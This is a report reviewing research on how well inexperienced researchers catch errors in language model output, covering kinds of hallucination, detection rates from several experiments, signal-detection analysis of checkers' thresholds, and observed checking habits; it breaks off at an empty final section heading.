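# How well inexperienced researchers check the output of language models, and what helps

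## What does it take to check a language model's output?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers use them to find literature, summarise papers, analyse data and draft arguments, often on subjects that are new to them. In this report, an inexperienced researcher is one who lacks the knowledge of the subject or method needed to judge the output unaided. Examples are a doctoral student on a first project and a professor of chemistry who needs a statistical method from epidemiology. An expert checker has the necessary knowledge and examines output that someone else has obtained or already checked.

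Verifying an output means establishing whether it is true, whether its sources support it and whether its reasoning holds before relying on it. These are separate questions, but people confuse them. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had a small team of doctoral candidates and professors grade chatbot answers, and found that the graders often confused correctness with relevance, consistency or grounding in sources.

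### Why fluent text can be wrong

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the basic procedure a language model uses to generate text. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text so far and repeats. This procedure has no step for looking up a statement. Products with web search give the model retrieved documents to work from, which removes some errors but leaves many.

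Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make false statements because they are fitted to the statistics of language, not because they write word by word. They compare two tasks, producing valid statements and sorting given statements into valid and invalid. They prove that, up to small correction terms, the rate of wrong statements in the first task is at least twice the rate of mistakes in the second. Models do both tasks well for spelling, which follows patterns, but there is no pattern from which to work out a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

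Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most of the tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. When Kalai and his co-authors asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of his dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong but plausible for his field.

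### Five kinds of error

Such failures are usually called "hallucinations". *HalluWorld* (2026) points out that the word covers failures that need different remedies. For someone checking an output, the useful way to group them is by what it takes to catch them.

| Kind of error | What is wrong | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The cited work does not exist | A database search |
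| Unsupported claim | The cited work exists but does not say this | The source itself, and the ability to follow it |
| Wrong fact or number | The statement is false | A reliable source for the fact, or knowledge of the subject |
| Logical error | The conclusion does not follow, even if every premise is true | The ability to redo the reasoning |
| Omission | Something that changes the picture is missing | Knowledge of what ought to be there |

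Fabricated references are easy to catch with the right tool but very hard to catch without it. According to *GhostCite* (2026), they arise when the model combines author names, journals and technical terms that often occur together in a field and puts them into the rigid format of a citation. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of such references, which found real-sounding surnames in author lists that match no paper, plausible venues paired with titles they never published, and titles a few words away from a real one. Reading a bibliography attentively doesn't expose these references because each field looks right and only the combination is wrong.

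Experts can also miss false citations when they aren't looking for them. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, recruited ten scientists through NASA's Langley Research Center and showed them a small, older model's answers to questions about papers they had written themselves. Only one scientist noticed false citation details unprompted, and only by luck, because there was a mistake in their own name. More of them noticed once a checklist asked about citations. Searching for every cited title is a better method than relying on expertise, and a first-year student can do it.

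Searching for a cited reference takes some care. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, year or identifier. A searcher therefore has to compare every field and not stop at the first similar title. An empty result also does not prove that a reference is fabricated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of the rise of non-existent citations, notes that scientists also cite non-English journals and news outlets, which makes false alarms likely.

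The database search does not detect a claim that the cited source fails to support. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of models that must cite their sources. One answer stated that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists and the citation's details are correct, but the paper says the questions must have answers that do not change over time. Oliveira and her colleagues found a cruder case, in which Gemini described a summit in Brussels that never took place and cited credible references about AI policy in general as support.

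The checker has to open the source and understand it to catch this. Two postgraduates working for Fan's team took about ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten answers, because they had to understand the papers first. They agreed on 92.5% of their judgments about content. So a beginner can often do this check, but it is slow, and they can't do it when the paper is too technical for them to follow.

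Better tools have not removed the need to check a model's output. On research questions, web search cut the share of claims with a failed reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have replaced both, and the questions were designed to be hard, so current products may have different rates. Search removed most of the failed references, which a beginner could have caught in a minute, but left a larger share of the unsupported claims, which take real work to catch.

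Beginners can easily catch some wrong facts and numbers but not others. One answer in the NASA study put the differences between a simulation and an experiment as high as 16%, but the paper gave a range of 1% to 14%. Anyone can catch that error by comparing the answer with the paper. Another answer concerned "BVI noise", the sound helicopter blades make when they hit the swirling air left behind by earlier blades. The model expanded the acronym as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" and discussed the wrong type of sound source. A beginner could have looked up the acronym, but the answer was internally consistent and gave them no reason to.

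Some logical errors are visible to any careful reader. Gemini correctly told Oliveira's team that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, then listed changes when asked what the charter had changed. Errors in research can be harder to see. Suppose a model reports that a drug lowered blood pressure significantly in women but not in men, and concludes that it works better in women. Both premises may match the cited trial, so looking them up would not reveal the error. The conclusion does not follow, because the difference between the groups needs its own test, and the trial may have included fewer men. The checker must know enough statistics to redo the inference. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude reasoning errors from their definition of hallucination, so a low hallucination rate on a test that uses this definition does not show that a model avoids such errors.

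Omissions are especially hard for a newcomer to catch. When asked for the main limitations of a modelling approach, the system in the NASA study discussed computing costs but missed the paper's central point, that the number of combinations grows exponentially. One of the scientists worried that users would not notice a missing section unless they had read the paper closely themselves. Every claim in such an answer can be accurate, so splitting it into claims and checking each, as Fan's team did, would not reveal the omission. A user can find what a summary of one paper left out by reading the paper, but doing the same for a literature review requires knowing the literature, which is what a beginner hoped to learn from the model.

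### Measuring how well someone checks

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker identifies as wrong. A false acceptance is a wrong output treated as right, and a false rejection is a right output treated as wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 statements, 20 of them wrong. A checker who flags 16 of the wrong statements and 8 of the right ones has a detection rate of 80%, with four false acceptances and eight false rejections. A checker who rejects all 100 has a detection rate of 100% without having told right statements from wrong ones, so the detection rate means little unless false rejections are also reported.

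Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat this as a problem of signal detection, a theory psychologists use for picking out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is the wrong output. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the same theory to separate two things that a single score mixes up: the ability to tell wrong from right, and the amount of evidence a person wants before deciding. The standard measure of the ability is

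d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. The checker above scores about 2.1. A more trusting colleague who flags only 10 of the 20 wrong statements, and 1 of the 80 right ones, scores about 2.2. Their ability is nearly the same, yet one lets through four errors and the other ten. Advice to "be more sceptical" moves a person along this scale of trust and need not improve their judgment at all.

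There is also a limit to what judgment alone can do for a beginner. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who has an answer of their own and decides whether to switch to the machine's. Their accuracy is

p(H)·p(AI) + p(H)·(1 − p(AI))·(1 − FAR) + (1 − p(H))·p(AI)·HR.

Here p(H) and p(AI) are the chances that the person and the machine are right on their own, HR is how often the person takes good advice when they were wrong, and FAR is how often they take bad advice when they were right. If the machine is right 80% of the time and a beginner 20% of the time, a beginner who accepts everything ends up right 80% of the time, and one who weighs the advice perfectly, 84%. An expert who is right 70% of the time and weighs the advice equally well reaches 94%. In the beginner's remaining 16% of cases, both answers are wrong, so choosing carefully between them can't help. For those, the beginner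 needs an outside source, a database, a calculation or another person.

How much outside checking is needed depends on the stakes. A research setting is high-stakes when a missed error can injure someone, misdirect treatment or become the basis of later work. A wrong melting point that would only embarrass the speaker in a seminar talk could be dangerous in a laboratory protocol. In high-stakes settings, accepting a wrong claim usually does far more harm than rejecting a correct one, so a low threshold for doubt makes sense. But rejecting a correct claim can also be dangerous, as when a researcher dismisses a correct warning about a drug interaction.

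### Checking a text and guessing who wrote it

Checking a language model's output means judging whether it is correct. Many studies have measured whether people can tell machine-written text from human writing, but their results are not evidence about checking. A researcher who has just asked a chatbot a question already knows where the answer came from, and text from either source can be right or wrong.

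In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) criticize most studies for asking only "real or fake?", which blurs a text's origin with its legitimacy. They had 1,054 participants rate news fragments on separate scales for each, and found that people could not reliably tell machine text from human text (about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which weakens the comparison). They had also checked the machine-written texts for factual consistency beforehand so that accidental errors would not affect the result, which means the study cannot show how many such errors readers catch. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports scores for judging both origin and truth. On truthful machine-written items, participants were right about the origin 44.6% of the time and about the truth 65.8% of the time. On fake ones, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%.

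Recognizing a model's text also takes different skills from checking whether it is correct. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025) gave 35 experts pairs of medical texts, one by a student and one by an early version of ChatGPT. The experts identified the machine's text in 70% of rounds, mostly from repetition and other features of style, and errors of content made little difference. Humanities scholars, who could not have verified the medical content, did nearly as well as the medical experts (65% against 72%), though with so few participants the study could have missed a real gap. In *Human-Written vs AI-Generated Texts in Orthopedic Academic Literature*, Hakam, Prill and colleagues (2024) found that two junior and two senior researchers could not reliably sort 25 abstracts by origin. That study also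 does not show whether any of them would have spotted a false result.

People can get better at recognising a machine's style. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) showed this in an experiment with 254 Czech speakers, in which one group received feedback after each guess and the other only at the end. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites work in which people who use language models daily for writing did very well at recognising machine-written text. This practice doesn't teach the subject knowledge, such as pharmacology, needed to check whether the content is correct.

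Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, had 99 students each read one machine-written dialogue about exercise and mental health. Students who were readier to admit the limits of their knowledge rated the pseudoscientific dialogues as less credible, but were no better at recognising that a machine had written them. The accurate dialogue scored highest, at 5.3 out of 7. A pseudoscientific dialogue with vague talk of exercise "detoxifying" the brain scored 3.7, and one about wholly invented electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles scored 3.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

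## How many errors do inexperienced users catch?

In experiments where people checked model outputs for known errors, they caught from about 15% to 92% of them. The experimenters had either planted the errors or collected a model's own mistakes and confirmed them beforehand. Nearly all the participants were students or other learners. A new researcher's detection rate is probably nearer the low end, because the highest rate comes from an experiment that required participants to judge every answer, and researchers rarely have to do that.

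### Noticing errors while learning

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, recruited 177 college students and adult learners to study introductory statistics with a chatbot's help. The team programmed the chatbot to make particular factual errors about the course topics. Participants worked through practice problems in an online learning environment much like Coursera's, where they could ask the chatbot for help. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot reply had a button under it for reporting a problem, and the team paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

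On average, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Their average accuracy on the practice problems was 25% to 30% when they had encountered a chatbot error, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Li and colleagues call the setting quasi-experimental, which usually means that people were not assigned to groups entirely at random. Differences between the people in each group might therefore explain some of the gap of at least 30 percentage points, but probably not all of it.

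The errors did not affect everyone equally. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often. People who had used chatbots less, and people whose first language was not English, were less likely to report errors. But scores fell furthest among women and among people who knew less statistics to begin with. So the people who reported the fewest errors were not necessarily the people whom the errors hurt most, and a count of reports can't stand in for a measure of harm. (The same team has since studied redesigned chatbots, in Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*.)

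### Judging answers on request

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, found a much higher detection rate, using errors that a model had made by itself. They first gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 46 multiple-choice physics questions, 100 times each. The model was right 76% of the time on mechanics and 57% of the time on electricity and magnetism. Many of its mistakes recurred across attempts, and on two mechanics questions it chose the same wrong option all 100 times.

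The survey used four of the model's solutions, one wrong and one correct from each of the two subjects. The wrong ones came from questions on which the model usually chose the same wrong option. The participants were 38 engineering students at one university who had taken, or were taking, a course in at least one of the subjects. Each student saw the question, the model's chosen option and a short rationale, then said whether the solution was correct and how confident they were. They were told not to use AI.

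In mechanics, 36 of the 38 students rejected the wrong solution and 4 rejected the correct one. In electricity and magnetism, 34 rejected the wrong solution and 12 rejected the correct one. Across both subjects, students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 judgments (7.9%) and rejected correct ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%). One passage in the article states that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but by these counts they were better at it.

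Deutsch and Oca report a correlation of −0.36 between how often students used AI and their "hallucination detection accuracy", but this can't show that frequent users missed more errors. The accuracy score is the number of correct verdicts out of four, and 16 of the 22 wrong verdicts were rejections of correct solutions. Low scores therefore mostly reflect distrust of good answers, although the paper treats the correlation as a warning about heavy use.

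Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, gave undergraduates the harder task of finding the errors in a longer text. The 639 students who completed the experiment at the main site all read the same machine-written report of about 1,200 words, which contained 12 planted errors. Four were faulty citations, either to works that don't exist or to real works that don't contain the conclusions attributed to them. Four were logical fallacies, such as reversed causation. In the other four, the evidence did not support the conclusion, for instance because the data supported the opposite one. Within a time limit, students marked what they thought was wrong and explained why. A mark counted only if the explanation identified the actual fault.

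The students caught 53.9% of the 12 errors on average, or between six and seven. They had spent the preceding weeks writing reports under four arrangements, three with AI and one without, and the group averages ranged from 51% to 61%. Students' satisfaction with their own work had almost no correlation (0.015) with how many errors they caught.

The 54% partly reflects how Fan and Chang built the test. They tried the errors out on a small pilot group, aiming for a detection rate between 20% and 80% for each type, and rewrote items whose type proved much too easy or much too hard. This makes sense for comparing groups, because a test that everyone passes can't show differences between them. But it makes the figure a poor guide to the share of a model's natural errors that students would catch.

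### Why the rates are so far apart

| Study | Who checked | What they had to do | Wrong items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 177 students and adult learners | Report errors noticed while solving statistics problems | About 15% |
| Fan and Chang | 639 undergraduates | Find and explain 12 errors in a report | 54% |
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | Call each of four short solutions correct or wrong | 92% |

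Part of the difference must come from whether anyone asked participants for a judgment. Deutsch and Oca's survey required students to judge each solution, and they had no other task. They also had good reason to expect errors, since the survey had already asked how confident they were in detecting AI hallucinations. Li's learners were solving practice problems and had to decide for themselves whether to check each reply. Researchers who use a model to get through a reading list are in much the same position as Li's learners, because they want to finish the list and nobody asks them whether each sentence is true.

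Fan and Chang's students also knew that they were looking for errors, but they had to work out where they were. People who judge short solutions one at a time can't overlook one, but they can pass over a faulty sentence in a 1,200-word text without ever judging it.

The three scoring rules also differ in how well someone who knows nothing could score. A student who flipped a coin for every solution in Deutsch and Oca's survey would have caught about half of the wrong ones. A learner who never pressed Li's button caught none. Guessing would earn almost nothing under Fan and Chang's rule, because students had to explain each error as well as mark it. Some of the gap between 92% and 15% would therefore remain even if the participants were equally good at finding errors.

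Learners may also have noticed more errors than they reported. A learner who noticed something odd, found the right answer in the textbook and carried on without pressing the button counts as having missed the error. The practice scores give a rough upper limit on how many learners noticed, whether or not they reported it. If those who noticed an error did as well as the error-free group, about 63%, and everyone else got the problem wrong, the actual average of about 27.5% would mean that 44% had noticed, since 0.44 × 63% is about 27.5%. Learners who missed the error presumably got some problems right anyway, which would make the true share lower. It could be higher only if learners who noticed an error did worse than the error-free group. Unreported noticing may therefore explain part of the low figure, but most learners probably did not notice.

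The material also differed in difficulty. Deutsch and Oca took their mechanics questions from a test of the most basic ideas in Newtonian physics, and the students had studied the subject or were studying it. Many could presumably solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Li's participants were using the chatbot to learn the material it got wrong. Some of them told the team that they checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That habit works for an engineering student reading about forces, but a newcomer to statistics knows too little to notice a conflict.

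Finally, the samples differ. Deutsch and Oca recruited their students through flyers and mailing lists, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI errors may be warier than most. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. But many of Deutsch and Oca's students were hardly inexperienced, since they could probably judge the answers unaided, whereas most of Li's learners could not.

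### Sensitivity and bias

Deutsch and Oca counted false rejections as well as false acceptances, so signal detection theory can separate the students' ability from their readiness to reject. The students' detection rate was 70 out of 76, or 92.1% (z = 1.41), and their false rejection rate was 21.1% (z = −0.80). Their sensitivity was therefore

d′ = 1.41 − (−0.80) ≈ 2.2.

A second number, c, measures the threshold for calling an answer wrong. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formula, which here becomes

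c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)] = −½ × (1.41 − 0.80) ≈ −0.3.

At c = 0, a person makes false acceptances and false rejections at the same rate. The higher c is, the more evidence they need before they call an answer wrong. The students' c was negative, meaning they were biased towards rejecting answers.

Whether −0.3 is a good threshold depends on how common errors are and how bad it is to miss one compared with rejecting a correct solution. If evidence for and against an answer follows two normal curves of equal width, as these formulas require, the students rejected a solution even when the evidence was only half as likely to come from a wrong solution as from a correct one (e raised to the power d′ × c is about 0.5). When half of all solutions are wrong, as in the survey, this threshold is best for someone who thinks a missed error is about twice as bad as a needless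 rejection. When only one claim in 20 is wrong, it is best for someone who thinks a missed error is about 37 times as bad. Missing an error in the dose in a treatment protocol may well be more than 37 times as bad as a needless rejection.

These estimates are imprecise, partly because they come from only four questions. Sensitivity was about 2.9 on the mechanics questions and about 1.7 on the electricity and magnetism questions, and each value depends on one wrong solution and one correct one. Four different questions could easily have given an overall figure of 1.5 or 3. The number of students also limits precision. Even if every judgment were independent, chance alone would leave the false acceptance rate anywhere between about 4% and 16%. Because each student judged only two solutions of each kind, the overall sensitivity of 2.2 describes the group and doesn't show how much students differed.

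### What the rates would mean for 1,000 claims

Suppose a literature review written with a model's help contains 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, and someone checks every claim as accurately as Deutsch and Oca's students did. They would catch about 46 of the errors and miss about 4. They would also wrongly flag 21.1% of the 950 correct claims, or about 200, so fewer than one in five of their roughly 246 flags would be right.

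In general, the share of flags that are right is

p·D / (p·D + (1 − p)·R),

where p is the share of claims that are wrong, D the detection rate and R the false rejection rate. In the survey p was one half, and about four rejections in five were right. In the literature review p is 5%, and about four flags in five are mistaken, though the checker is exactly as good as before. If a better model got only 10 claims in 1,000 wrong, the same checker would catch 9 of them and raise about 208 false alarms, so that only about one flag in 24 would be right. A person who keeps finding that their doubts were groundless may well stop acting on them, which would raise the number of missed errors just as the model improves.

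Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The first row of the table below uses the students' actual rates. The other two rows use the students' sensitivity of 2.2 with different thresholds.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards rejection (c = −0.3) | 46 | 4 | 200 | 19% |
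| Neutral (c = 0) | 43 | 7 | 127 | 25% |
| Leaning towards acceptance (c = +0.3) | 39 | 11 | 75 | 34% |

For high-stakes work, the first row is the best of the three, as long as the checker looks up every claim they flag. Of the 754 claims the checker lets through, 4 are wrong, or about 0.5% compared with the original 5%. The two postgraduates who checked cited claims for *HalluHard* needed about five minutes for each. At that pace, looking up the 246 flagged claims would take a manageable 20 hours or so, compared with about 83 hours to check all 1,000 against their sources.

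A checker who rewrote or deleted every claim they doubted, without looking anything up, would remove 46 errors but also spoil or delete 200 correct claims. The review could end up with more errors than the model originally made.

Li's learners did much worse. Someone who reported 15% of errors would catch 7 or 8 of the 50 in the review. The published figures don't include false reports, so we can't calculate the learners' sensitivity or say how many correct claims they would flag.

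### Why the rates may not carry over to research

Most of the differences between checking a literature review and answering a four-question survey would lower the detection rate. Deutsch and Oca's students made four judgments, while someone checking a review makes 1,000 and will get tired. The students could expect errors, but a researcher who has just read 40 correct claims in a row has less reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and may unintentionally require stronger evidence before calling it an error. The physics questions also contained all the information needed to answer them, whereas many claims in a review can be checked only against another paper.

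Other differences could help researchers catch more errors than survey volunteers do. Researchers can open the cited source, ask a colleague and come back to a claim the next day. They may also care more about accuracy, since their names will be on the result.

The largest difference is probably knowledge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested people on questions that most of them could not have answered. In the first round of experiments, about 120 adults in the United States saw exam or trivia questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all old by now, and they got between 50% and 63% of the chosen questions right. Participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen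 wrong one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Under the same assumption of two normal curves, that result corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.35, against 2.2 for the engineering students. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.35 and the students' lean towards rejection would catch about 34 of the 50 errors in the literature review, but would also flag about 520 correct claims. Only 6% of their flags would be right, compared with 5% if they flagged claims at random, so the flags would be almost useless for deciding what to look up.

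The 1,000-claim example uses the students' rates, so it describes someone checking material they have already studied. A chemist reviewing papers in their own branch of chemistry might do as well or better, though that comparison needs evidence from experts. The same chemist reading about survival analysis for the first time may be much closer to the people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

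### The closest evidence on researchers

Brief searches of preprints and PubMed, a database of medical papers, found no experiment that planted errors in a model's output and counted how many of them graduate students or research staff caught. The closest study is about programming and dates from ChatGPT's first year. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They analyzed the answers sentence by sentence and judged that 52% contained something incorrect. Most of the code had valid syntax, but many answers rested on a misunderstanding of the question, and some of the code could never have worked, such as a loop set to run while a number is both below 0 and above 10.

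Seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer then judged a sample of these answers. Each question came with ChatGPT's answer and one that a human had posted on the site, in random order and identical formatting. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They could also skip questions on unfamiliar topics. They still failed to identify 39% of the wrong answers.

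Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or roughly two minutes per answer. All of them ran code from at least one answer. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors when checking meant running a program or reading long documentation. Half of the participants blamed their own lack of expertise. The team found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing its errors, but with 12 people, a real relation could easily have gone undetected.

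The 52% error rate comes from a model that has long since been replaced by better ones, but the 39% miss rate reflects how well people check, and better models may not have improved it. If newer models no longer make the crude mistakes, the remaining ones could be harder to see. Kabir's participants already had trouble with plausible errors in 2023. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in about 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

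## How do early-career researchers decide what to check, and why do errors get past them?

In most of the experiments described so far, the experimenters chose which outputs people would judge. Researchers at work choose for themselves, often in a second or two, and they will miss any error in a passage they don't check, however good their judgment is. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers make such choices. Eleven were doctoral students and five were postdocs, in fields from law and finance to data visualisation. Ten had worked on their topic for a year or less.

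Each participant spent 30 minutes on a task from their own research that they had already planned to do with a language model. They thought aloud and shared their screen, then answered interview questions. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The consent form described a study of information seeking and did not mention checking, so participants had less reason to act more careful than usual.

Sixteen sessions can show what kinds of reasons researchers have for checking or not checking, and how particular checks go wrong, but not how common any of this is. They also don't give a detection rate, because the team did not count the errors in the answers, and some of the answers that participants accepted unchecked may have been correct. Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that they could not see most of the quick decisions not to check, even though participants were thinking aloud, so the reported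 reasons come mainly from decisions that participants noticed they were making.

### Clashes with prior knowledge

All 16 participants compared answers with what they already knew, and they often checked the source when the two conflicted. Two doctoral students, for instance, did so when they thought the model had credited a claim to the wrong people. When participants asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they checked the parts that seemed off. When the paper was new to them, they often accepted the summary without checking, partly because they thought models were good at summarising and partly because checking didn't seem worth the effort.

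Li's statistics learners had the same habit. Looking up only the claims that seem odd catches only the errors a reader knows enough to notice. If a newcomer can notice one wrong claim in five, the other four stay in the text, however carefully the newcomer checks the claims that seem odd.

Participants disagreed about whether to check answers on subjects they knew little about. A doctoral student in psychology admitted accepting such answers if they sounded plausible, while four others said checking was essential whatever the topic. One data visualisation student did both in a single session. When she read about a kind of evaluation that was new to her, she realised how little she knew and started looking for sources. When she came across another unfamiliar term, "participatory impact", she said she had never heard of it and so guessed it was useful.

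Familiarity could also lead people to accept an answer. A doctoral student in management was collecting ideas about race and feminist movements when "intersectionality" came up in the model's output. She knew the concept and the scholar behind it, Kimberlé Crenshaw, so she decided to build on it and look in a digital library later. That was reasonable for this concept, but a model can easily attribute a claim to a well-known scholar who never made it, and recognising the name doesn't help a reader notice the error.

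### The task and the cost of checking

How much participants checked also depended on what they wanted from the model. Those looking for literature checked most, following links and searching for titles because they distrusted the model's references. Of the three who wanted ideas for a proposal, two did not check the sources the model gave. "It's the idea that counts," one of them said. The third, who had worked in journalism, was stricter. Participants who asked questions to expand their knowledge often put off looking at sources, and those who wanted a method generally waited to check it until they came to use it.

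So researchers in this group checked most carefully for fabricated references, the best-known failing of language models, and were more relaxed about summaries. Yet when Fan and colleagues tested models with web search, they found several times as many unsupported claims as failed references. Summaries of an uploaded paper may contain fewer unsupported claims than answers assembled from the web. Even so, participants probably spent some of their effort looking for fabricated references, which better tools have made less common.

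Noticing an error did not always lead to a check either. Six participants spotted inaccuracies and accepted them. One student saw that a summary said GPT-4 where the paper had used GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, and decided that it "kind of doesn't matter". The difference can matter a great deal in data visualisation, her field. It may not have mattered for her purpose, which was to understand the paper's dataset, and she did check what the summary said about the data. But a reader has to understand a paper fairly well to know which errors about it are harmless.

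### Checks put off until writing

Six of the 16 said they would check later, when they needed the information for a thesis, a paper or a review protocol. One said he wouldn't report anything he wasn't sure of. Checking later protects the sentences that end up in the paper, but not earlier decisions such as which papers to read, which method to learn and which idea to drop, because those decisions may never be written down for anyone to check.

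Information can also keep influencing people after it has been corrected. Visani Scozzi and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which people kept reasoning from things they had first believed. They add that new researchers may never get around to checking. Waiting to check a laboratory procedure until it is used is even riskier, because the harm comes from using a wrong procedure.

Surveys suggest that some researchers skip checks entirely. In a survey reported in *GhostCite*, 13 of 75 researchers who use AI said they cite papers a model suggests without reading them, and 39 of 94 authors said they copy ready-made reference entries without checking them. Because respondents were admitting to bad practice, the true shares may well be higher. Bad experiences evidently don't make everyone check, since 31 of the 75 said they came across fabricated references "often" or "very often".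 *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study of employees more broadly, in which 66% relied on models' output without checking it.

Interviews can give a more reassuring picture than observation. For *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025), Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues interviewed eight researchers, half of them doctoral students, about how they write literature reviews with models. The interviewees said they strongly distrusted the models and constantly checked their output, and one spoke of the need to "always double-check". Nine of the 16 researchers in the observed sessions also said that they did not trust language models. The sessions show that a person can sincerely distrust models in general and still accept the particular answer on the screen.

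### Answers that look right

When readers can't judge the content of an answer, they rely more on its appearance. A doctoral student in health services said that she liked "the look of" the references in an answer. Others were suspicious of the references they saw because they had come across invented ones before. Three participants noticed that a long answer cited at most five sources in its text but listed many more, 33 in one case, and two of the three investigated. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites other studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The small team that graded chatbot answers for Oliveira and colleagues relied more on such surface cues as the tasks became denser, even with criteria in front of them.

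A less obvious cue is an answer's opening paragraph, which often paraphrases the request and so can make an off-topic answer look relevant. One postdoc asked about an impairment other than blindness and got an answer that mentioned that impairment at the top but then presented results for blind people. Another was looking for papers on storytelling in health service design. When the second answer had little to do with storytelling, he first suspected his own wording, because he had written "narratives" in his request. He then reread the whole conversation and realised that the first answer had mentioned storytelling only in its introduction, and that none of the papers it listed were about storytelling.

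Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this the "illusion of relevance" and attribute it to habits of conversation. A person who restates your question gives you a chance to correct them, and you expect what they say next to fit the restatement. A model's reply continues without a pause for correction, and the rest of it may not fit. Titles can produce the same illusion. The management student found that a paper with a highly relevant title was not relevant to her question, and said she couldn't have known this without checking the paper itself.

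### Length and confident wording

In the second round of their study, Steyvers and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on two features of style: expressed certainty and length. They repeated their test with 179 new participants, but instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to do so at three lengths. The longest versions were between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest were about nine words, with just the answer and the expression of certainty. The researchers varied the wording independently of whether the answer was right.

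People believed answers more when the wording was more confident. They also believed answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and believed bare answers least. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Guessing would give a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one 50% of the time. People did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare answers, and the data favoured no real difference between the two. So the mere presence of an explanation may persuade readers who can't evaluate it.

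In the multiple-choice parts of the study, participants also had to answer the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so disagreeing with the model did not improve their accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two explanations for why models write so persuasively, but tested neither. The first is that developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer detailed ones. The second is that a model writes its explanation after it has produced an answer, so the most likely continuation is text that supports that answer, whether or not it is correct.

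In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) observed 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, in think-aloud sessions and found that a confident tone hid which outputs most needed scrutiny. If every sentence sounds equally certain, readers can't use tone to decide what to check first. Still, a confident tone sometimes prompted checking. Two participants went to the source because a statement seemed too bold, and one of them said she did so when a bold claim came without a reference. Another doubted a summary because it didn't sound like the paper's authors. These readers knew how academics in their field normally write, which a complete newcomer would not.

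### After a successful check

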